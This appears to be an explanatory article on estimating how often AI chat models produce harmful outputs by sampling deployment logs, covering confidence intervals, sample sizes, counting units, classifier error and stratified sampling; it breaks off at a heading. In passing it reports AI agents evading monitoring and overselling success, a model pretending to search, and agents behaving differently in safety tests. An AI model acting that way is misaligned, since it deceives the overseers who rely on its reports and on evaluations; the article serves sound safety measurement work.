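# Estimating how often an AI model produces harmful outputs by sampling its deployment logs

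## Estimating a rate from a small random sample of conversations

Companies that offer AI chat assistants keep logs of what their models produce. A small share of the logged conversations contain something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon or agreement with a user's delusion. Developers, auditors and regulators want to know that share so they can compare models, check whether a fix worked and decide how much effort a problem deserves. The logs contain millions of conversations, too many to read, so they have to estimate the share from a sample.

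The prevalence of a harm is the share of a defined set of conversations in which it occurs. For serious harms, it tends to be very small. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. About 0.076% of them carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), from OpenAI, tracked 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude.

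In an invented example, a log holds 1,000,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain a harmful output. An auditor doesn't know how many are harmful and wants to estimate the number. The auditor has a list of all the logged conversations, which survey statisticians call the frame, and can draw from it in any way. Human reviewers read each drawn conversation and label it yes or no for whether it contains the harm. They have time to read 2,000 conversations, which is the reading budget. We assume for now that the conversation is the right thing to count and that the reviewers label correctly, though neither assumption is safe in practice.

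### Why the draw has to be random

In a simple random sample, a computer picks the 2,000 conversations so that every possible set of 2,000 is equally likely. Each conversation then has the same inclusion probability, or chance of entering the sample, which is 2,000 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 500. Each sampled conversation therefore has a weight of 500, meaning that it represents 500 conversations in the log. If the reviewers find two harmful conversations, the auditor estimates that the log contains 2 × 500 = 1,000, a prevalence of 0.1%.

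This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the design could have drawn equals the true count. Each of the 1,000 harmful conversations has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. It adds 500 to the estimate if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so it contributes exactly 1 on average, and all 1,000 together contribute 1,000. This holds whatever the harmful conversations are like, and even if a handful of users produced most of them, because it depends only on the chance of selection, which the auditor set and therefore knows.

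Nobody knows that chance for a set of user reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They do not rely on reports because many harms go under-reported, some users do not report content they went looking for, and rare categories yield too few reports to monitor. Across the platform's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

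User ratings can be misleading about where harm occurs. On Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so searching thumbs-down conversations would be a poor way to find this harm. The same data showed the problem growing between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell how much of the growth came from a change in which users give feedback. Drug regulators reached a similar view of voluntary reports long ago. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, official guidance advises against using rates of spontaneous reports to say how frequent a side effect is. Hand-picked transcripts can likewise show that a harm exists but not how often it occurs.

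A large pile does not make up for this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved an identity for the error of any sample average, random or otherwise:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the log, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the labels across the log, and ρ is the correlation between being harmful and being in the sample. Suppose that users report 50,000 of the million conversations, and that a harmful conversation is twice as likely to be reported as a harmless one. The reported conversations then include 100 harmful ones, or 0.2%, which is double the true rate. The correlation behind this error is only about 0.007. The usual formula for a margin of error, applied to 50,000 items, gives a range of 0.16% to 0.24%, so the auditor would be confident in a range that excludes the true rate. Meng's own example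 was the 2016 US presidential election, for which he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for self-reported support for Donald Trump. At that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million survey answers was about as accurate as one from 400 truly random answers.

Random selection makes ρ zero on average. In any single sample, ρ typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, and this difference is the sampling error.

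### The baseline: 2,000 random reads

The estimate is correct on average, but an auditor gets only one sample, which can give an estimate far from the true rate. In the invented log, where 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 conversations contains two harmful ones on average. The chance of finding none is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. The chance of finding one is 27%, two 27%, three 18%, and four or more 14%. An auditor who finds one will estimate a rate of 0.05% and an auditor who finds four will estimate 0.2%, even if both classify every conversation correctly.

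The standard error puts a number on this scatter. It is the typical distance between the estimate and its average over repeated samples, and its square is the variance. For a share p and n reads it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.001 × 0.999/2,000) ≈ 0.00071,

or 0.071 percentage points. That sounds small until one sets it beside the rate of 0.1%: the standard error is 71% of the thing that the auditor wants to measure. For rare harms there is a shortcut. The relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of positives, and 1/√2 is 0.71.

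By the same shortcut, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that means reading about 100,000 conversations, fifty times the budget, which would take 5,000 hours at three minutes each. Even then, a 95% interval would extend about 20% above and below the estimate.

This is why large published studies with narrow ranges lean on machine labels. Sharma and colleagues put the share of conversations with signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief at 0.048%, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. They could be so precise because a model classified all 1.5 million conversations. Two thousand human reads would have turned up about one such case. (The interval allows for sampling error only, and leaves out any mistakes by the classifier.)

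The formula for the standard error omits the size of the log, which has little effect when the log is much larger than the sample. The exact version multiplies the result by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), because a conversation cannot enter the sample twice. For the million-conversation log this factor is 0.999. With the same prevalence and the same 2,000 reads, the standard error is 0.067 percentage points for a log of 20,000 conversations and 0.071 for logs of a million and 100 million. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. In terms of the identity, as the log grows, the error that random selection leaves in ρ shrinks about as fast as the middle term grows.

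A sample of 2,000 conversations is too small for a precise estimate because it contains only about two positives. This would be true for a log of any size, so it doesn't matter that the sample is only 0.2% of this one. The size of the log matters only when the sample is a large part of it. The simple formula requires reading about 384,000 conversations to get a 95% interval within 10% of the true rate. The exact version reduces this to about 277,000, which is still more than a quarter of the log.

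### Intervals for very small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that is supposed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The method's coverage is the percentage of samples in which it actually does so. The textbook method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the estimate in place of the unknown p in the standard error formula. It relies on the bell-shaped normal curve, which describes large counts well but is a poor approximation for a count of two.

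Two positives in 2,000 reads give a textbook confidence interval of −0.039% to 0.239%, but prevalence cannot be negative. The problem is worse with zero positives, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had read the whole log. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed both failures on a real 20-question test of how well language models use tools. By their formula, the lower end of the interval for a sample of 2,000 falls below zero when there are one, two or three positives.

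In the invented log, the textbook interval has a coverage of about 86%, and nearly all the misses come from samples with no positives. Reading more conversations does not always raise the coverage. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 reads and then drops to 79.2% at 592. With exactly one positive, the upper end of the interval is about 2.958 divided by the number of reads, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 reads. About 15% of all samples contain exactly one positive, and their intervals all start to miss the true rate at once. The auditor of the invented log would see the same drop just before 3,000 reads. At 3,000 the coverage is about 80%, lower than at 2,000.

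Bowyer and colleagues warn about samples of fewer than a few hundred data points. That threshold suits the tests they study, where a model may get anywhere from none to all of the questions right. It is too low for rare harms, because a sample of 2,000 conversations with two positives behaves like a very small sample. The bootstrap, a popular method that redraws many new samples from the original one to see how much the estimate varies, doesn't help. If the original sample has no positives, the redrawn samples won't have any either.

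The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is a better method because it uses the probabilities of the counts directly. If 2,000 conversations are read and two are positive, the lower end of the interval is the prevalence at which the chance of finding two or more positives would be 2.5%, or about 0.012%. The upper end is the prevalence at which the chance of finding two or fewer would be 2.5%, or about 0.36%. The interval's coverage is never below 95% and is often well above it.

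The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but repairs the standard error. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is the one that p itself would imply. Solving for p, with x positives in n reads, p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a probability distribution over the possible values of the prevalence and updates it with the data. The starting distribution is Beta(½, ½), which carries little information. After x positives in n reads, it becomes Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. If there are no positives, the lower end is set to zero instead.

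| Positives in 2,000 reads | Estimate | Textbook | Exact | Wilson | Jeffreys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.184% | 0% to 0.192% | 0% to 0.126% |
| 1 | 0.05% | −0.048% to 0.148% | 0.001% to 0.278% | 0.009% to 0.283% | 0.005% to 0.233% |
| 2 | 0.10% | −0.039% to 0.239% | 0.012% to 0.361% | 0.027% to 0.364% | 0.021% to 0.320% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.031% to 0.469% | 0.081% to 0.582% | 0.107% to 0.584% | 0.095% to 0.547% |

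For the invented log, the Wilson interval has a coverage of about 95%, and the exact and Jeffreys intervals about 98%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found coverage near 95% for the Wilson interval in simulations of small AI evaluations, using yes-or-no data sets of 15 to 100 items. Average coverage was 95.3% for the Wilson interval, 83.7% for a close relative of the textbook interval, and 82.5% for the bootstrap. In the worst setting, coverage fell to 90.8% for the Wilson interval and 16.6% for the bootstrap.

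Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. But their paper also shows that both can be unreliable when the true rate is close to zero, as it is for rare harms. The Wilson interval's coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is about 0.18 divided by the number of conversations read. In a sample of 2,000, that is a prevalence of roughly 0.009%, which is realistic for a severe harm. The Jeffreys interval's upper limit is too low when the sample contains no positives, and Brown and colleagues suggest replacing it with the exact limit in that case. An auditor who wants to state that a harm is no more common than some figure is therefore better off with the exact interval. The Wilson interval is fine for following a rate from month to month, and Sharma and colleagues used it.

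With two positives, the choice matters little. The exact interval runs from about 120 to about 3,600 harmful conversations in the log.

### When the reviewers find nothing

The invented log contains 1,000 harmful conversations, but more than one in eight auditors would find none in their sample. What can those auditors report about the rate of harm?

Suppose that the true prevalence is p. The chance that n random reads all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high prevalence makes a clean sample very unlikely, so the auditor can rule out every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So the 95% upper bound is very nearly 3/n, a result that goes by the name of the rule of three. Two thousand clean reads put the bound at 0.15%, or 1,500 conversations in the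 log. (The table has 0.184% for the exact interval because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end.)

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They reminded surgeons that a complication absent from a series can still happen to the next patient. Similarly, a model can still produce a harm that reviewers did not find, so a safety report of no instances has almost no content unless it includes the number of randomly sampled conversations they read. Finding none in 200 is consistent with a prevalence of up to 1.5%, and finding none in 20,000 with one of up to 0.015%.

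The rule can also be used in reverse. Three divided by a harm's prevalence gives the number of conversations an auditor must read to have a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once. Sheahan and Carroll used it this way for their sample of roughly 100,000 conversations, which had a 95% chance of including a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003%. In the invented log, a harm with a prevalence of 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 conversations. If a harm occurred in only ten of the million conversations, the auditor would have to read about 260,000 for the same chance.

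A bound can mislead if people treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, which analysts choose out of caution, may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. For example, suppose an auditor checks 2,000 randomly sampled conversations for twenty kinds of harm and finds none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% for each kind, and the same bound for all twenty combined, because the sample contained no harm of any kind. Adding the twenty separate bounds would instead suggest that up to 3% of conversations might be harmful.

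The paper recommends putting existing knowledge into a Bayesian prior and basing the decision on the whole posterior distribution. It argues against supposedly neutral priors because they can lead to conflicting advice. For example, if reviewers find no harmful outputs in 2,000 conversations, the posterior mean prevalence is 0.025% with the Jeffreys prior but 0.05% with a uniform prior. A prior based on real information would be better. If last month's sample had two harmful conversations in 2,000 and this month's has none, combining them under the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.06%.

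That calculation assumes the rate has stayed the same since last month, but the auditor is often trying to find out whether it has. It seems sensible to publish the plain bound, which doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion, and to keep the Bayesian calculation for internal decisions, with its starting assumption written down.

### Detecting a change

Most developers care about changes at least as much as about levels. They release a new model and want to know whether it is worse than the old one. This takes two samples, one from each period, and both have sampling error. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of n reads each is

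√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

The auditor has to guard against two mistakes. By convention, one accepts a 5% chance of announcing a change when there is none, which means that the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. One also wants a good chance, conventionally 80%, of noticing a real change of a given size. This chance is the power of the comparison. To reach 80%, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

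n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)².

For a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% this comes to about 23,500 reads in each period.

| Change in prevalence | Reads needed in each period |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% to 1% | about 1,060 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | about 78,400 |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | about 1,650,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,100 |

This formula also relies on the normal curve, so the first row is only a rough guide, because the earlier sample would contain about one positive. As the last row shows, confirming that a fix has halved a harm requires reading twice as many conversations as detecting that the harm has doubled, because the difference is half as large.

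A developer that reads 2,000 conversations in each period has only about a 13% chance of detecting a doubling in prevalence. The prevalence would have to rise roughly sixfold for that chance to reach 80%. A finding of "no significant change" after a release is therefore weak evidence that the prevalence didn't rise.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report typical settings of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Language models label the content, and the sampling favours content that is widely seen or looks risky. Because errors on neighbouring days are correlated, the team treats its version of the formula as a best case and checks it against past data. In many policy areas, shifts in topic and inconsistent labelling change the daily figure more than sampling error does, so a larger sample does not help in those areas.

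A real change in prevalence may also have little to do with the model. In the invented log, one user who coaxed the model into 1,000 more harmful conversations over a weekend would double the prevalence. A large enough sample would detect the doubling, but an analyst would have to check who wrote the conversations to see that the model had stayed the same.

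## What a prevalence figure counts

A single user who doubles the prevalence of harmful outputs over a weekend would barely change the share of users who received one, which is also a prevalence figure. Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know what each one counts (turns, conversations, users or views), out of what total, over what period and under what definition of harm. The reader also needs to know which items were missing from the sampling frame. Published figures for AI harms differ on all of these points.

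### One log, three rates

Suppose the invented log covers one week and contains 1,000,000 conversations with 200,000 users, in which the model gives 5,000,000 responses, called turns. The 1,000 harmful conversations contain 1,500 harmful turns and involve 400 users. The last column shows the rates after one new user adds 1,000 harmful conversations like the others.

| Unit | Harmful | Total | Prevalence | After the weekend |
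| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn | 1,500 | 5,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| User, in that week | 400 | 200,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

All of these rates are correct. The turn rate describes how often the model produces harmful output, and the user rate describes how many people the harm reaches. Human reviewers need the context of a response to judge it, so the example will count conversations. Pinterest counts views instead, because an image there can reach one viewer or a million.

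The turn rate is not always the lowest of the three. If the harmful conversations were role-plays with 50 harmful turns each, 1% of all turns would be harmful, ten times the conversation rate. If one user had produced all 1,000 harmful conversations, the user rate would be 0.0005%.

The share of users who encounter a harm also depends heavily on the period measured, and a weekly share isn't enough to calculate a yearly one. If every user has a 0.2% chance of encountering the harm each week, independently of other weeks, about 10% will encounter it within a year. If the same 0.2% of users encounter it every week, the yearly share is still 0.2%.

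The unit has to match the way the auditor draws the sample. A program that picks turns at random will land in a 50-turn conversation 50 times as often as in a one-turn conversation. The sampled turns give an unbiased estimate of the turn rate, but the conversations they come from are longer than average, so if long conversations go wrong more often, the estimated conversation rate will be too high. If the auditor draws whole conversations instead, 2,000 of them contain about 10,000 turns, but those turns give a less precise estimate of the turn rate than 10,000 independent ones would, because harmful turns cluster within conversations.

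An experiment in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI conversations, illustrates how strong the clumping can be. A second model played the user and continued the conversation after the first response. When the first response had broken a requirement, the second, third and fourth responses each broke it again 67% to 69% of the time, so a four-turn conversation that started with a violation contained about three on average. Because the benchmark scores only the first response, its published rates are lower bounds on the violations a user will see in a longer conversation.

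The choice of unit can also change how two models compare. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested each of several models in 500 three-turn conversations in which the user says they intend to self-treat. In the first turn, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same rate of unsafe responses, at 20.0% and 20.4%. Averaged over the three turns, the rates are 36% and 47%. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe response is 59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74% for GPT-5.4.

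### What the user wrote and what the model wrote

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), user rates and message rates stand side by side.

| What the messages may indicate | Users active in a week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

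(In the first row, the message figure has a wider definition than the user figure. It includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

For psychosis and mania, the user rate is about seven times the message rate, so an affected user sends, on average, about one seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten flagged ones. A small user rate can still mean many people. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

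None of these figures counts harmful outputs. They describe the state of the user, and a model that answered every such message perfectly would have the same figures. The rate of harmful responses to people in that state is a product:

share of messages that show the state × share of those messages that the model answers badly.

For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimated that its recent updates had cut the second factor by 65%, but it did not report the level. Its test results don't show the level either. The new model complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, but OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses. People can also disagree about what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who rated the model's responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to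 77% of the time.

In the Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues counted something the model did. They rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for "reality distortion potential". A conversation is severe if, for example, the model confirms a delusional belief or presents fabricated information as fact. Knowing role-play does not count. They rated 0.076% of conversations as severe.

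The rate depends heavily on the cut-off. A conversation is rated moderate if, among other things, the model fails to challenge a significant misperception. The researchers described the pattern using 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, which make up at least 0.48% of the total, more than six times the severe rate. If a conversation counts only when the user shows signs of having adopted a distorted belief, the rate falls to 0.048%. The researchers consider this a likely lower bound because people who act on a false belief rarely return to the same conversation to report it.

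### Small sampling error, larger classifier error

The researchers estimated the 0.076% figure from a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from a week of consumer traffic in December 2025. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, and passed on the remaining 110,233, or 7.35%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for circumstances that might make it worse, such as a user in crisis. It rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion, which Anthropic reports as roughly 1 in 1,300 of the whole sample.

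With so many conversations, sampling error is small. The Wilson interval for 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%, or about 6% of the estimate either way. It does not account for mistakes by the two models, which are a larger source of error.

To measure how many relevant conversations the screening model misses, the researchers ran both models on all 5,000 conversations in a set that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screening model discarded 11.7% of those that the stronger model rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. The published rates appear to be plain shares of the 1.5 million conversations, with no correction for this loss. If the main study missed the same share of severe cases, the true rate would be 0.076% divided by 0.883, or 0.086%, which lies outside the interval.

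That correction is rough. Screening lost fewer severe cases than mild ones, which would make the correction too large. The correction also comes from conversations with user ratings. The screening model kept 22% of those but only 7% of ordinary traffic, so it may have discarded a larger share of the harmful conversations in ordinary traffic.

False alarms have the opposite effect, inflating the count, and the study has little evidence about how common they are. If Opus wrongly rated just 300 of the 110,233 conversations it processed (0.27%) as severe, more than a quarter of the 1,140 severe cases would be false. A human labeller checked 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. The model's rating was the same in 74% of cases and within one level in 96%. But moderate and severe are only one level apart, and 50 conversations are far too few to detect a false-alarm rate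 of 0.27%. Even if the labeller had read 50 random conversations and found no false alarms, the rule of three would only have put the rate below 6%.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Classifying another million conversations would narrow the interval around each estimate but would not change the classifier's false positive or false negative rates. They checked the classifier on far fewer conversations than they studied, and an auditor with enough reviewers to read 2,000 conversations could have checked it much more thoroughly.

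### Turn rates and missing traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, counts turns and reports rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 of them. Before a new model's release, the researchers estimated how often it would misbehave. They picked user turns uniformly at random from conversations with an older model, cut each conversation off at that point and had the new model write the next response. A language model then graded that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

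In real traffic, GPT-5.4 produced responses that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs at a rate of 5.2 per 100,000 turns. Anthropic's rate for severe reality distortion is 76 per 100,000 conversations. Because one rate counts turns and the other counts conversations, Claude is not necessarily 15 times as bad, even though Anthropic's number is about 15 times as high. If the average Claude conversation had ten turns and each flagged conversation contained one bad turn, Anthropic's figure would be 7.6 per 100,000 turns, and most of the gap would disappear. The definitions, grading models and users also differ, so the two figures can't show which model is safer.

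The 1.3 million conversations cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. They come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with a file attached. They say that their rates describe this filtered set of conversations.

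Missing traffic can matter more than anything an auditor does with the logged traffic. Suppose that another 250,000 conversations in a private mode never reached the invented log. If 0.5% of them were harmful, they would add 1,250 cases to the 1,000 in the log, and the prevalence across all 1,250,000 conversations would be 0.18%. An auditor could not discover this from a sample of the log, however large. Without any information about the missing conversations, the auditor could only say that the overall prevalence lies between 0.08% and 20%. A private mode might well have a higher rate, since someone with harmful plans has a reason to choose it.

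A sampling frame can also exclude items by design. Anthropic used a screening model to remove conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the view that a model should not empower such users. Those conversations stayed in the denominator of 1.5 million but could not be counted in the numerator.

Outside researchers usually can't access the private logs. One possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. An estimate of 10 per 100,000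 could therefore mean a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, and better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent private conversations, compared with 2.44 with WildChat.

WildChat did not give accurate estimates for agentic behaviour, where the model uses tools or works through a task in many steps. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to such behaviour as in the others. WildChat conversations contain little agentic behaviour. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting.

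Agents also need their own unit, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in one session. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of overselling success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. If every session had 100 actions and each bad session had one lapse, a rate of 2% per session would be 0.02% per action.

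### Which weeks, and how rare a harm

A rate describes the period in which it was measured, even when its label names only a model. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The change of model mattered more only in the categories whose rates moved the most. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users asked for may not explain all of the variation. Whatever the cause, a figure for "GPT-5.2" from one week in December may not hold in January.

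Forecasts of these rates are hard to judge. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

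Studies of this kind can't reliably detect behaviours that occur below a certain rate. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit found no new kinds at all. They had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.0029%.

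The rule of three would have given 0.0004% for the same sample. This figure is lower because the rule applies to a single known harm that the reader recognises at first sight. Someone looking for harms that nobody has yet described needs to see several examples before noticing a pattern. The 0.003% also depends on the audit never missing a pattern with ten examples. The evidence for this is thin, because the pattern that the audit caught in a retrospective test, calculator hacking, was fairly common.

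### Hard prompts, repeated tries and severity

Safety reports often give failure rates on prompts that the developer chose for their difficulty. These rates are not prevalences, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. The table uses Williams and colleagues' data to compare the two kinds of rate for GPT-5.4 and shows how far apart they can be.

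| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Harmful turns in real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% |

No single factor converts between the columns. The rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 350 times for self-harm. In the last two rows, the model passed every hard prompt but still failed in real use. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 turns. In the 13 cases where a category's real rate changed by at least half, hard prompts predicted the direction 7 times, about what chance would give, and the simulation predicted it 12 times.

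Such gaps arise partly from choosing hard prompts, but a test result may also partly reflect what the model thinks the tester wants. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

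Prevalence also differs from the chance that a particular prompt produces harm. A model's outputs are partly random, so the same prompt can produce harmless output 99 times and harmful output the next. The expected prevalence is the average of these chances over all the prompts that users send. If 100,000 of the million conversations open with a prompt that has a 1% chance of producing harm, the log will contain about 1,000 harmful conversations. It will also contain 1,000 if 1,000 users each send a prompt that always produces harm. The prevalence is 0.1% in both cases, although only the second prompt is a reliable way to get harmful output.

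An attacker who can retry many times is likely to succeed even with the 1% prompt. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. This is why OpenAI, in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, gives attackers a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. A prevalence figure reflects what users did during the logged period, and those users may not have included a determined attacker.

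Prevalence gives every harmful conversation the same weight. The 1,000 in the invented log could all be mild flattery, or 999 could be flattery and one a working recipe for a weapon, and the rate would be the same. It is therefore better to report a separate rate for each level of severity, as Sharma and colleagues did, but this works only for levels common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it, and an auditor who read 2,000 conversations would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing it. For failures this rare, OpenAI continues to rely on adversarial tests and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke them.

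## Stratified sampling

A simple random sample of 2,000 conversations from the invented log contains about two harmful ones, so the reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. A classifier that takes little compute can check every conversation in the log and flag those that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose it flags 20,000 of the million conversations, including 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The auditor can use the flags to decide how many conversations to read from the flagged and unflagged groups. Counting the flags would greatly overestimate the number of harmful conversations, because 96% of the flags are false alarms, and reading only flagged conversations would miss the other 200 harmful ones.

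In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the log into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate simple random sample from each. Here the flagged and unflagged conversations are the two strata. Dates, products or topics could also define strata.

### The estimate and its variance

The sample from each stratum gives an estimate of the prevalence in that stratum. The auditor combines these into a weighted average:

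estimate = Σ W_h × p̂_h

Here W_h is the share of the log that belongs to stratum h, p̂_h is the share of sampled conversations from that stratum that reviewers label harmful, and Σ is the sum over all strata. The auditor knows every W_h exactly because the classifier has checked the whole log. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the auditor samples at random within each stratum and human reviewers supply all the labels.

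The samples are independent, so their variances add. If stratum h has prevalence p_h, its labels have a standard deviation of σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), and n_h reads estimate its prevalence with a variance of σ_h²/n_h. Multiplying an estimate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h², which gives

variance = Σ W_h² × σ_h²/n_h.

(This leaves out the small correction for sampling without replacement.)

The simplest way to divide the reads is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the reads as it has of the log. Every conversation then has the same inclusion probability, as in a simple random sample, but the number of flagged conversations in the sample no longer depends on luck. The variance becomes Σ W_hσ_h²/n, where n is the total number of reads. For a simple random sample it is

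(Σ W_hσ_h² + Σ W_h(p_h − p)²)/n,

where p is the overall prevalence. Proportional allocation removes the second sum, which measures how much prevalence differs between strata. It therefore helps a lot when the strata are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless, and very little when each one is a mixture.

### Neyman allocation

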